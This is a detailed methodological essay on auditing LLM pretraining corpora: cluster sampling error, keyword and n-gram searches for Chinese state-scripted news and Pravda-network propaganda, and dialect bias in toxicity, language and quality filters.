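Taking more documents from the same clusters adds little precision. Raising the number from 100 to 200 in each of the 2,000 clusters doubles the sample to 400,000 documents, but that sample is only about as precise as 36,500 independent documents. Doubling the number of clusters instead would make it about as precise as 67,000.

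Clustering could change the result of the Chinese check on 4,000 items. If a company drew 100 items from each of 40 files, with the same ρ, the sample would be only as precise as about 670 independent items. A corpus with 4.5 percent unqualified items would then pass more than one time in four, instead of one time in 15 under independent sampling.

### Two audits that sampled files

*What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) was one of the first audits of this kind. Luccioni and Viviano took a random 1 percent of the files in a crawl from late 2020 and kept 5,835,339 pages after filtering by language. Three detectors flagged hate speech on 5.24, 4.02 and 6.38 percent of the pages. If the pages were independent, sampling error would be about 0.02 percentage points either way, and a design effect of 100 would raise it only to 0.2. The highest and lowest rates differed by more than two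 points, so a larger sample would not have settled how much hate speech there was.

Clustering matters more when the property is rare. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to estimate how many documents in 12 corpora contain African American Language, a variety of English. For the largest corpora, they took files in a pseudo-random order until they had about 250 gigabytes. The table compares their estimates with the raw counts. The last column shows how wide the 99 percent interval would be if all the documents were independent.

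| Corpus | Documents sampled | Documents flagged | Flagged ÷ sampled | Printed estimate with 99% interval | 99% interval if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 38 million | 10,470 | 0.03% | 0.03% ± 0.005 | ± 0.0007 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 105 million | 11,673 | 0.01% | 0.01% ± 0.004 | ± 0.0003 |
| RedPajama-v2 | 176 million | 684,099 | 0.39% | 0.18% ± 0.09 | ± 0.0008 |
| Olmo-mix | 238 million | 317,178 | 0.13% | 0.02% ± 0.001 | ± 0.0002 |

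For FineWeb, the printed interval is roughly seven times as wide as it would be under simple random sampling, so the design effect is about 50 and the 38 million documents give about the same precision as 750,000 independent ones. Slight similarity between documents in the same file could cause this. With a million documents per file, a within-file correlation (ρ) of 0.00005 would be enough. The RedPajama-v2 interval is about 110 times as wide as under simple random sampling, so its 176 million documents give roughly the precision of 15,000 independent ones.

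For RedPajama-v2 and Olmo-mix, the raw counts also differ from the printed estimates by far more than the intervals allow. Deas and colleagues mention in an appendix that file sizes varied, but don't explain how they combined the files or why the numbers differ. They may have averaged the shares from each file instead of pooling the documents.

Averaging the flagged shares of files can give a very different answer from pooling their documents. Suppose a sample has nine files of 100,000 documents each, with 0.1 percent flagged in each file, and one file of 1.1 million documents, with 0.6 percent flagged. The average of the ten shares is 0.15 percent. Pooling gives 7,500 flagged documents out of 2 million, or 0.375 percent. The pooled figure is higher because pooling weights each file by its number of documents, while averaging weights all files equally.

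When every file has the same chance of selection, the pooled share is usually the better estimate for the corpus. Its interval must be calculated from the variation between files, because a few large files can dominate the result. Unequal file sizes could plausibly explain the gap between the printed and pooled shares for RedPajama-v2. They explain the gap less convincingly for Olmo-mix, where the pooled share is more than six times the printed one and the narrow interval suggests that the files were fairly similar. One of the printed numbers may be wrong. If an audit rule set a 0.3 percent limit, RedPajama-v2 would pass by the printed estimate but fail by the pooled one.

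### Counting everything

Elazar and colleagues ran most of their analyses on entire corpora instead of samples, so their counts of websites and document lengths have no sampling error. They built tools for counting and searching and ran them on a single large machine over ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes.

A full count still includes the detector's mistakes. Elazar and colleagues searched all of The Pile, another open corpus, for email addresses, then checked 100 random matches and found that 43 percent were real. The 95 percent interval for that share runs from about 33 to 53 percent, so the number of real addresses is uncertain by almost a quarter in either direction.

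Since then, researchers have also made full counts of subtler properties, provided the classifier takes little compute to run. Deas and colleagues ran their dialect classifier over eight complete corpora, the largest with 2.5 billion documents. Ceron and colleagues judged political leaning with a 70-billion-parameter language model, so they had to sample.

### Searching by keyword

The search tool that Elazar and colleagues built also made it easier to collect documents on a chosen topic. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used it to find documents about 32 US Supreme Court cases in five corpora. For *Baze v. Rees*, a case about executions, the keywords were "lethal injection", "capital punishment" and the names of the two parties. The researchers had a language model score each document from 1 to 5 for how strongly it supported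 the court's decision, and took the average score as the corpus's stance.

Keyword search can reach topics that a uniform sample would miss. Xu and colleagues scored between 57 and 2,005 documents from Dolma for each case. Dolma has billions of documents, so a uniform sample of 200,000 would probably contain none of those scored for a given case.

The result describes only documents that match the keywords, and the choice of keywords can favour one side. The list for *Gonzales v. Carhart* included "partial birth abortion", a phrase that opponents of the procedure prefer. The search could miss articles that use only doctors' usual term, "intact dilation and extraction". Xu and colleagues also left out documents of more than about 4,000 words. For *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia*, about a Catholic agency that would not accept same-sex couples as foster parents, 113 documents matched the keywords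 but the model scored only 59.

Xu and colleagues tested their method by repeatedly dropping a random fifth of the documents for each case and recalculating the average score, which hardly changed. This test can't show the effect of documents the search missed, because it only drops documents the search found. It also understates sampling error, because the average of a random 80 percent of a set varies only half as much as the average of a new sample as large as the full set. The intervals they label 95 percent run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so they are actually 90 percent intervals.

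### Tokens, duplicates and repeated sources

To estimate a share of tokens instead of documents, the auditor has to weight each sampled document by its length, so a few long documents can strongly affect the result. The longest document in The Pile is an encyclopedia of 28 million tokens, while the average document has about 1,360. A random sample of 200,000 documents would usually contain about 270 million tokens. If it included the encyclopedia, that document would make up about 9 percent of the sampled text.

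Weighting documents by length gives a design effect of roughly 1 + (standard deviation of length ÷ average length)², as long as length is unrelated to the property being measured. If the standard deviation is three times the average, the design effect is 10, so 200,000 documents give about the same precision as 20,000 equally weighted ones. An auditor can avoid this loss by picking random positions in the text and labelling the passage around each one. Every passage then has equal weight, and long documents such as encyclopedias don't need a single label.

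Elazar and colleagues found that about half of the documents in RedPajama, the predecessor of RedPajama-v2, were duplicates, as were more than 60 percent of those in The Pile. Simple random sampling correctly gives a text with a thousand copies a thousand chances of selection if the model will train on all of them. If the developer removes duplicates before training, the auditor should remove them before sampling.

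Copies also multiply classifier errors. In the web corpus OSCAR, a notice telling visitors to register before logging in appears 1.8 million times, or in about 0.4 percent of all documents. A classifier that wrongly flagged this notice would add about 0.4 percentage points to the flagged share. Deleting exact copies would still leave near-copies, because templates like the phone directory's produce pages that differ by a few characters.

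Developers may also repeat a source during training because they consider it especially good. Suppose 90 percent of a corpus is web text with a prevalence of 1 percent, and 10 percent is reference text with a prevalence of 10 percent. The prevalence in the corpus is 1.9 percent. If developers train the model on the reference text three times and the web text once, the prevalence in the training text, counting repeats, is 3.25 percent.

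Such weights don't always make much difference. The developers of OLMo 2, an open language model, used 90 percent of its pretraining computation on Dolma and 10 percent on Dolmino, a more heavily filtered dataset. Weighting the counts in Ceron and colleagues this way gives a left-leaning share of about 4.4 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for Dolma alone.

### Before or after filtering

Luccioni and Viviano audited web pages that had not been filtered for quality. They divided the pages into three equal groups by how closely the text resembled Wikipedia. Pages with at least three terms from a list of sexual words made up 1.36 percent of the whole sample, but 0.42 percent of the most Wikipedia-like group and 3.11 percent of the least. One hate speech detector flagged 5.77 percent of the most Wikipedia-like group and 5.66 percent of the least. A developer who kept only the most Wikipedia-like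 pages would therefore remove most of the sexual content but hardly change the share flagged as hate speech. This means an auditor can't use a single correction to convert results for raw data into results for filtered data.

A filter can also change the prevalence of something it was not designed to remove. C4's developers removed documents containing banned words, which cut about 8 percent of all documents but about 37 percent of those that Deas and colleagues' classifier labelled as African American Language. RedPajama-v2 is a pool of web pages from which developers make their own selections, so neither 0.18 nor 0.39 percent necessarily applies to the text that any particular model was trained on.

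## Tracing state-written news in web text

An auditor who wants to avoid judging ideology can start from texts of known origin and search a corpus for copies of them. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX for news that the Chinese state writes or selects. CulturaX is an open training corpus of cleaned and deduplicated Common Crawl pages. About 3.1 million of its 189,486,611 Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent, matched.

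The texts of known origin came from two collections. One holds 530,694 newspaper articles that an earlier project had traced to government scripts. *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (Waight, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes these as government-written articles that newspapers must reprint with light changes. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news. Cleaning and removing duplicates left about 622,000 articles to search with.

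### Comparing five-word sequences

Two people who write independently about the same event will share many words but few long runs of words. The method therefore compares sequences of five words:

1. Split each document into words. Written Chinese has no spaces, so a program has to decide where each word ends.
2. List every sequence of five consecutive words. A document of 12 words has eight of them.
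3. Turn each document into a vector that records how often each sequence occurs in it.
4. For a web page with vector a and a state article with vector b, compute the cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| × |b|). It is 0 if they share no sequence and 1 if they are identical.
5. Take the page's highest similarity to any state article. The page matches if this is 0.2 or more.

When no sequence occurs twice within a document, the cosine is the number of shared sequences divided by √(sequences in the page × sequences in the article). Suppose a state article reads "All departments must firmly protect the safety of the people this winter" and a web page reads "The bus company must firmly protect the safety of the people aboard". Each has 12 words, which form eight five-word sequences. They share four of these, from "must firmly protect the safety" to "the safety of the people". The similarity is 4 /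 √(8 × 8) = 0.5, well above the cut-off.

If the bus company had written "security" instead of "safety", the similarity would be zero, because all four shared sequences include that word. A single word change matters less in longer documents, but the method cannot detect a thorough paraphrase.

Whether a page matches also depends on its length. A page that reprints a whole article will match if it is no more than 25 times as long as the article, but a page that quotes a fifth of an article may not. For example, if the article has 500 sequences, the page has 2,000 and they share 100, the similarity is 0.1. A page made up of short extracts from many state articles can also fall below the cut-off for each article.

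The sequences need to be long because each page has 622,000 chances to match. If one unrelated pair in ten million reached the cut-off by chance, about 6 percent of pages would match.

### Checking the cut-off by hand

To choose the cut-off, Waight and colleagues had two research assistants read a random sample of pairs, stratified by similarity. Each pair consisted of a CulturaX page and a scripted article that shared at least one five-word sequence. The assistants judged whether the overlapping text had been copied, either from one to the other or into both from a third text.

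Among pairs with a similarity of 0.2 to 0.3, just above the cut-off, one assistant saw copying in 85.6 percent and the other in 94.8 percent. Both percentages were higher for more similar pairs. Across the whole sample, the two assistants agreed on 88.2 percent of pairs, with a kappa of 0.66. Agreement near the cut-off may have been lower than this overall kappa, because pairs with very high or very low similarity are easier to judge.

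These percentages estimate precision on the audited corpus itself. If every match were only as reliable as those just above the cut-off, between 1.40 and 1.55 percent of the corpus would contain copied text, depending on which assistant is right. The difference is nearly 290,000 documents. The 1.64 percent figure has no sampling error because the researchers compared every document.

Waight and colleagues don't state how many pairs the assistants read in the validation, so a reader can't put a confidence interval around either percentage. They used the same validation to pick the cut-off and measure its precision, which tends to overstate the precision. The validation also left out articles from the app, although the researchers expect these would have given similar results.

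Waight and colleagues also do not estimate sensitivity. Their method misses any copying with a similarity below 0.2, and a small rate of copying below that threshold could add up to many documents.

Errors in the reference collection can also cause false matches. Its scripted articles are those that the earlier project predicted to be scripted, from a pool of about 10 million. If the project mislabelled an ordinary article that hundreds of websites had reprinted, each of those pages would be a false match, even though the assistants would correctly confirm that the text was copied.

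### Political pages and the comparison with Wikipedia

Matches were much more common among pages about Chinese politics. Waight and colleagues searched for nine political keywords or keyword combinations, and the share of pages that matched ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the search term. Pages that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

The highest figure, 24 percent, is for pages about plenary meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee. To be included, a page had to contain the Chinese terms for "Communist Party", "Central Committee" and "plenary session". Official reports use these formal names, while other writers often shorten them, so the search over-represents pages in official style. The figure may therefore be too high for Chinese writing about Party meetings in general.

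The researchers also report that state-scripted news is 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia, a figure repeated in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), a summary from a co-author's university. That ratio compares copies of state news found anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own website, which make up 0.04 percent of the corpus, but other sites copy Wikipedia too. When Waight and colleagues searched for the text of 745,640 Wikipedia articles with the same cut-off, 0.13 percent of the corpus matched. On this fairer comparison, state news is about 12 times as common.

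### Why a list of websites misses most of the copies

A simpler way to look for state media is to list the websites that publish it and count their pages. Waight and colleagues tested how much of the copied text this would find. Their list had 3,383 mainland Chinese news websites, plus every address under gov.cn, the government's domain. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, the study's companion page, 141.1 million of the documents had usable web addresses.

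The listed websites supplied 7.64 percent of all documents and 12.2 percent of the matches. The table applies these shares to a million documents, assuming that documents with usable addresses match at the overall rate.

| | On a listed website | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches state news | 2,000 | 14,400 | 16,400 |
| Does not match | 74,400 | 909,200 | 983,600 |
| Total | 76,400 | 923,600 | 1,000,000 |

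The list of government and news sites detects copied state news with a sensitivity of 12.2 percent and a precision below 3 percent. Waight and colleagues consider this sensitivity a likely lower bound, because their list probably leaves out some government and news sites. But the list also includes commercial news portals such as Sohu, so a list of only state-owned outlets would catch fewer matches.

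Adding the ten websites with the most matches to the list would hardly help, because together they supplied about 21,000 matches, or 0.7 percent of the total. Some are obvious sources, such as the Xinhua news agency, but others belong to a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a publisher of online fiction. In the Princeton summary, co-author Brandon Stewart describes the same phrasing moving through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages.

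Lists of websites can still answer a different question, namely how much of a corpus comes from certain publishers. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted pages from state-funded and state-controlled media in FineWeb and its multilingual companion FineWeb-2, two open web corpora. They had a language model suggest web addresses for outlets in an existing database, checked each one by hand, and ended up with 1,183. For Chinese, their result is far below the others:

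| What the researchers counted | Corpus | Share of Chinese-language documents |
|---|---|---|
| Pages on state media websites (Li and colleagues) | FineWeb-2 | 0.2% |
| Text shared with state news (Waight and colleagues) | CulturaX | 1.64% |
| Pages on government or court websites (Waight and colleagues) | CulturaX | 1.65% |
| Pages on government or news websites (Waight and colleagues) | CulturaX | 7.64% |

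The second and third figures are almost equal by coincidence. Most of the pages that share text with state news are not on government websites, and most pages on government websites contain no such text. Chinese web text would pass or fail an audit rule that limited "state media" to 1 percent of a corpus, depending on which of these counts the rule used.

A list of websites is more informative in smaller languages, where a few publishers can supply much of the web. Li and colleagues found that state media made up 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of Belarusian ones.

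The labels on such a list need as much care as the addresses. Li and colleagues report that outlets under state editorial control supplied 93 percent of English-language state media pages in 2025, and independent public broadcasters supplied the rest. They used the database's 2025 labels, which had just reclassified the US agency behind Voice of America from "independent" to "controlled". With the 2022 labels, the figure for the same pages is 82 percent.

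### What a match leaves open

A match shows that a page and a state article share wording, probably because one copied the other or both copied another source. It doesn't show what the page's author thinks of it. A critic who quotes a long passage from a scripted article to rebut it can match in the same way as a newspaper that reprints the article under orders.

The research assistants also judged whether the page and the article had the same main subject. They agreed on 75 percent of pairs, with a kappa of 0.55. At every level of similarity, their most common answer was that one or both texts had no single subject, usually because the web page combined unrelated items. Because most matched pages share only some sections with a state article, the share of text that is copied must be smaller than the 1.64 percent of documents that matched.

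Some matches may involve no script. Chinese officials and journalists use long stock phrases for political topics, and a short notice made up mostly of them could reach the cut-off. Waight and colleagues think the spread of this standard language across the Chinese internet probably explains more of the matches than the reprinting of scripts.

Scripted articles are not always about politics, either. SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice*, a Stanford research centre's brief on the earlier project, classifies about 20 percent of them as crime and crises and 4 percent as everyday livelihood issues. An auditor who counted every match as political content would include some flood warnings and police reports.

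The count also misses much state influence, including paraphrases, articles that censors removed, and state news outside the two collections. Waight and colleagues ran the same comparison on a random 5 percent of CulturaX, using a broader collection of 7.2 million articles from Xinhua and about 90,000 transcripts of the state broadcaster's evening news. They found a consistently higher match rate. The 1.64 percent figure therefore depends on one definition of state news, and a reasonable auditor could choose a wider one.

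### Whether such a share can change a model

Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't run this comparison on it. Waight and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by giving commercial models the first half of each of 1,000 phrases typical of state news. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the test on newer models and found much higher rates. These results suggest that the phrases were in the training data, but they can't be used to estimate what share of the data the phrases made up.

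The researchers then tested whether state news can change a model's answers. They took Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its original training data, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted articles and another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. They trained a third on ordinary CulturaX pages with little or no overlap with state news. They then gave all versions, including a base model with no added Chinese text, the same short training in following English instructions.

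Each model answered, in Chinese, 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, compared each retrained model's answer with the base model's and picked the one more favourable to China. If the extra training had no effect, GPT-4o would pick the retrained model's answer about half the time. It picked the answer from the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles almost 80 percent of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the base model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democracy.

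The comparison with unscripted newspaper articles is the strongest part of this design, because it separates the effect of scripted text from the effect of Chinese news on similar topics. The main result also held for a newer model, Llama 3.1. The result was weaker when the researchers translated the instruction-training data into Chinese.

With 144 questions, the binomial interval around 80 percent runs from about 72 to 86 percent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the questions are clustered in 19 templates with different names filled in.

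The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of state news at the 1.64 percent share found in CulturaX. In the version that gave the 80 percent result, all of the added text was scripted. At CulturaX's share, 6,400 documents would include about 105 matches, most of them only partly copied, and the researchers did not test such a mixture. The model also read the scripted articles near the end of its training, when text tends to have more influence. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely this resembles commercial training. Their experiment makes it plausible that state news at this scale affects models, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Later research on deliberately planted documents addresses how little text is enough to affect a model.

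### Searching for the Pravda network by domain

In April 2026, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, searched Common Crawl's index by domain for Russian propaganda. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examines the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish in dozens of languages. The researchers counted the indexed pages from the network's English-language site and compared the count with the site's own list of its pages. Common Crawl held 37 of the site's pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

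A search like this takes few resources and covers the entire archive. Nobody has to judge individual pages, and repeating the search for each crawl shows growth over time. Like a keyword search, it finds pages too rare to turn up in a random sample.

But a page can appear in the index even if the archive doesn't contain its article. DFRLab also searched for Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names, and found many of its websites in the index. The researchers opened several of the archived pages and found no article text in any of them. The sites load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run. A count of addresses would have included these empty pages.

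Common Crawl's archive also doesn't show what a developer trained on, since developers filter and deduplicate the pages first. DFRLab tried to test what a large Llama 3.1 model had trained on by giving it the opening sentence of known articles. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It could have learned the text from RT's website or from copies elsewhere. The test can't yet work for the Pravda network, because most of its articles are newer than the model's training data.

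The model did not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, another propaganda site, although the archive had nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab concludes that archiving is not enough to get text into a model. The conclusion is reasonable, but this test supports it only weakly. Models can reproduce only a small part of their training data, around 1 percent in an estimate that Waight and colleagues cite for one older model, so the articles may still have been in the data.

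The Pravda network's text also appears elsewhere on the web. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts more than 15 million articles since June 2023 and describes all of them as republished from Russian state media, Telegram channels and official websites. A developer who blocked the network's domains could still train on the same text from its original publishers. Matching the articles' wording, as Waight and colleagues did, would find those copies.

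A domain list can also include the wrong sites. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains linked to the Pravda network and found 879,992 documents for 2020 alone, although the network's current country-specific sites date from the summer of 2023, according to DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*. About two thirds of Brandizzi's documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak. The list probably caught ordinary journalism, because *Pravda* means "truth" and both an established Slovak daily and the independent news site Ukrainska Pravda use the word in their names. Brandizzi classified only about 2.68 percent of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

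*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde tried to remove such material from the training data for its model for 34 European languages. Tilde first removed websites on blacklists of propaganda domains, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. It then used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted those with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents, presumably including independent reporting on the war.

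## Dialect errors in language, toxicity and quality filters

Tilde chose what to delete by topic, but many developers use filters that score every page and drop those that score poorly. Language filters may keep pages that look like English, toxicity filters drop pages that look offensive, and quality filters keep pages that resemble a collection of good writing. All three can make more mistakes on one variety of a language than on another. This differential error affects an audit in two ways, because filters shape the corpus and auditors use similar classifiers to count what is in it.

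### How a filter comes to score dialect low

OpenAI described the quality filter for its 2020 model GPT-3 in enough detail for others to rebuild it. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, did so as follows:

1. Take 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages that were popular on Reddit. These are the reference text.
2. Take 240 million words from random Common Crawl pages as the contrast.
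3. Train a logistic regression to tell the two apart from the words and short phrases on a page.
4. Score each new page by the estimated probability that it belongs with the reference text.

The classifier learns a positive weight for words that are more common in the reference text and a negative weight for words that are more common on the ordinary web, without anyone judging whether a page is well written. In a simplified version that treats words as independent, each weight is the logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies. If "finna", which means "about to" in African American Language, is four times as common in Common Crawl as in the reference text, each use in this version divides a page's odds of passing as good text by four. Three uses divide them by 64, whatever the page is about.

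Language filters estimate the probability that a page is in English. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists cut-offs that range from 0.5 for Meta's first LLaMA model to 0.99 for C4. A filter with a cut-off of 0.99 can drop a page in an unfamiliar variety of English even if it gives the page a score of 0.98. Toxicity classifiers usually learn from human labels, so they also learn the labellers' mistakes.

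### Toxicity labels and African American English

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied two collections of tweets widely used to train toxicity classifiers. Crowd workers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in one and 100,000 in the other. In the smaller collection, the probability that a tweet was in African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive".

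The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels. Among tweets that the crowd workers had not labelled offensive, it wrongly flagged 46.3 percent of those in African American English and 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on African American English, at 94.3 percent compared with 87.5 percent. Crowd workers had labelled more than three quarters of the collection offensive, and a classifier that flags nearly everything in a group will have high accuracy if nearly all the tweets in that group are labelled offensive. An auditor who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better on African American English.

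Suppose 5 percent of the documents in each variety are actually offensive, and the classifier catches 90 percent of them in both. With these false-positive rates, it would flag 48 percent of the dialect documents and 13 percent of the others. Correcting both figures with the classifier's overall false-positive rate of 17.9 percent would widen the gap, because the Rogan-Gladen formula would give a prevalence of 42 percent for the dialect and −7 percent for white-aligned English. Recovering the 5 percent requires separate error rates for each variety.

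Those false-positive rates are calculated by treating the crowd workers' labels as correct. Sap and colleagues also tested whether the labels depend on what annotators know about dialect. They had new workers rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each version of the task. Without extra information, workers said the tweet could offend someone in 42.5 percent of ratings of African American English tweets. This fell to 33.1 percent when the instructions identified the dialect, and to 30.1 percent when workers were asked to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figures aren't necessarily the right ones. But changing the instructions lowered the figure by as much as 12 points, which is larger than most sampling errors in an audit.

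The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a study that trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found racial bias in all of them. It also cites evidence that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

### What C4's blocklist removed

C4's developers took their blocklist of banned words from a public list originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used the same dialect classifier as Sap and colleagues to examine whose English the blocklist removed. The classifier's developers built it from census data on race and ethnicity and 60 million tweets with known locations. It estimates how likely a text is to be in African American, Hispanic-aligned, white-aligned or other English, and Dodge and colleagues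 gave each document the most likely label. The blocklist removed 42 percent of documents labelled African American English, 32 percent of Hispanic-aligned ones and 6.2 percent of white-aligned ones.

The removal rate of 37 percent given earlier comes from Deas and colleagues, who later ran the same classifier on C4 with and without the blocklist:

| | Without blocklist | With blocklist | Removed |
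|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 7.6% |
| Labelled African American Language | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37.2% |

The five-point difference from the 42 percent in Dodge and colleagues may come from processing details, such as how the programs split text into words.

Some of these removals were what the developers intended, so 37 percent is not a false-positive rate. Deas and colleagues had native speakers judge some of the texts, and the speakers found a larger share of the removed texts inappropriate than of the retained ones. But the blocklist also removed a lot of harmless text. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed pages of all kinds into 50 clusters and found that only 16 were largely sexual. Those 16 held 31 percent of the pages. Other clusters were about medicine, law or politics.

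Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested two word lists, one of them used in C4's filtering, and two toxicity classifiers. Two annotators read 500 sentences from Common Crawl and would have kept 88.5 percent of the content that the filters flagged. Their kappa was only 0.46, and the researchers had deliberately over-sampled sentences on which automated systems disagreed. The 88.5 percent figure therefore doesn't show how often these filters are wrong on ordinary web text. The study looked at mentions of gender and region, not dialect.

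### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

Gururangan and colleagues used their copy of the GPT-3 filter to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Average scores per school were higher for larger schools and for those in richer, more urban and better-educated areas.

Each effect was modest, but they add up. With the other factors held constant, an entirely rural county scored about 7 percentage points below an entirely urban one, and doubling local home values added one point. For example, the regression predicts a gap of about 13 points between the following two schools. The first has 250 students and is in a county that is 80 percent rural, where 15 percent of adults near the school have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. The second has 2,000 students and is in a fully urban county, where 65 percent of adults near the school have degrees and a typical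 home costs $800,000.

These factors explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools, and the study did not measure dialect. Subject matter had much larger effects on individual articles. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. A gap in scores between two groups of writers can therefore come partly from the topics and lengths of their articles.

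The filter's scores did not track other measures of quality either. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. For essays from English exams for foreign students, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' mark did.

### When the dialect classifier is most confident

Much of this evidence depends on a program that identifies dialect, and that program makes errors too. Deas and colleagues checked the program in their study of 12 corpora. The published estimates of the share of documents labelled African American Language range from 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, to 0.18 percent in RedPajama-v2. The estimates for the largest corpora are uncertain, for reasons given in the earlier section on sampling.

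Three annotators judged 1,054 C4 texts that the classifier had labelled as African American Language. All three were native speakers of the dialect with training in linguistics or computational linguistics. They looked for any recognisable features of the dialect, whether or not these sounded natural. The table shows their results by the probability the classifier had assigned.

| Classifier's probability | Documents in C4 | Annotators found dialect features |
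|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and over | 120 | 23.0% |

Annotators agreed with the classifier less often when its confidence was higher. This pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The sampling plan implies about 105 judged texts in each of the lowest and highest confidence bands, which gives 95 percent intervals for agreement of roughly 35 to 55 percent in the lowest band and 15 to 32 percent in the highest.

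Many of the wrongly labelled documents were lists of search terms and the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The classifier learned from tweets which words are typical of which group, and it does not take grammar into account. A page of rappers' names scores very high because almost every word on it is typical of the dialect's speakers. A real conversation in the dialect also contains hundreds of ordinary English words, which probably lower its score.

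Song lyrics are a different problem because they can contain real dialect features without resembling everyday speech. About 12 percent of the C4 documents labelled as the dialect shared at least eight consecutive tokens with a collection of hip hop lyrics. The classifier also gave this label to other varieties, including Hawaiian Creole.

Weighting each band by its number of documents gives an overall precision of about 42 percent, or some 25,000 correct labels among the 60,204 documents in the table. But the classifier labelled 280,604 documents in C4 as African American Language. With four categories to choose from, the winning category can have a probability below 0.5, and nobody judged the 220,000 or so documents where this happened. The share of C4 that the classifier correctly labelled therefore depends on an assumption about them:

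| Assumed precision below 0.5 | Correctly labelled documents | Share of C4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25,000 | 0.007% |
| 42%, as above 0.5 | 118,000 | 0.03% |
| 100% | 246,000 | 0.07% |

Precision rises towards the bottom of the judged range, so the first row is unlikely. The rows still span a tenfold range, and they omit dialect documents that the classifier labelled as something else. If one in a thousand of the remaining documents in C4 were in the dialect, that would add about 365,000 documents, more than the classifier's whole count. African American Language is probably rare in these corpora, since even with those documents added, the total would be less than 0.2 percent of C4. The exact percentages are much less reliable, as are comparisons between corpora that contain different amounts of lyrics and search spam.

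Annotators thought that 51 percent of the C4 texts in which they saw dialect features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human at all, and others were social media posts by companies imitating the dialect. A count of dialect features includes such texts, so an auditor who wants to know how much of a corpus represents the people who speak a dialect would have to exclude them.

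### Sixteen filters

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality. They compared RedPajama-v2 documents that the classifier gave at least a 0.8 probability of being African American Language with an equal number that it gave at least a 0.8 probability of being white-aligned English. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American Language documents a lower average score, which makes those filters more likely to remove them.

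There are two reasons for caution. Native speakers found dialect features in only about 30 percent of the C4 documents that scored at least 0.8. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "dialect" group was something else, often lists of search terms that a quality filter should remove. The dialect documents were also about a third shorter on average. In the school newspaper regression, being that much shorter would lower a document's score by 5 or 6 points even if the dialect were the same.

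Two of the three exceptions were filters that used Wikipedia as their reference text, although Wikipedia contains little dialect. Subject matter may explain this. Lucy and colleagues found that a classifier trained to identify Wikipedia-like text ranked websites about music and bands among the highest. If many documents in the dialect group were about rappers, such a filter could score them highly for their topic.

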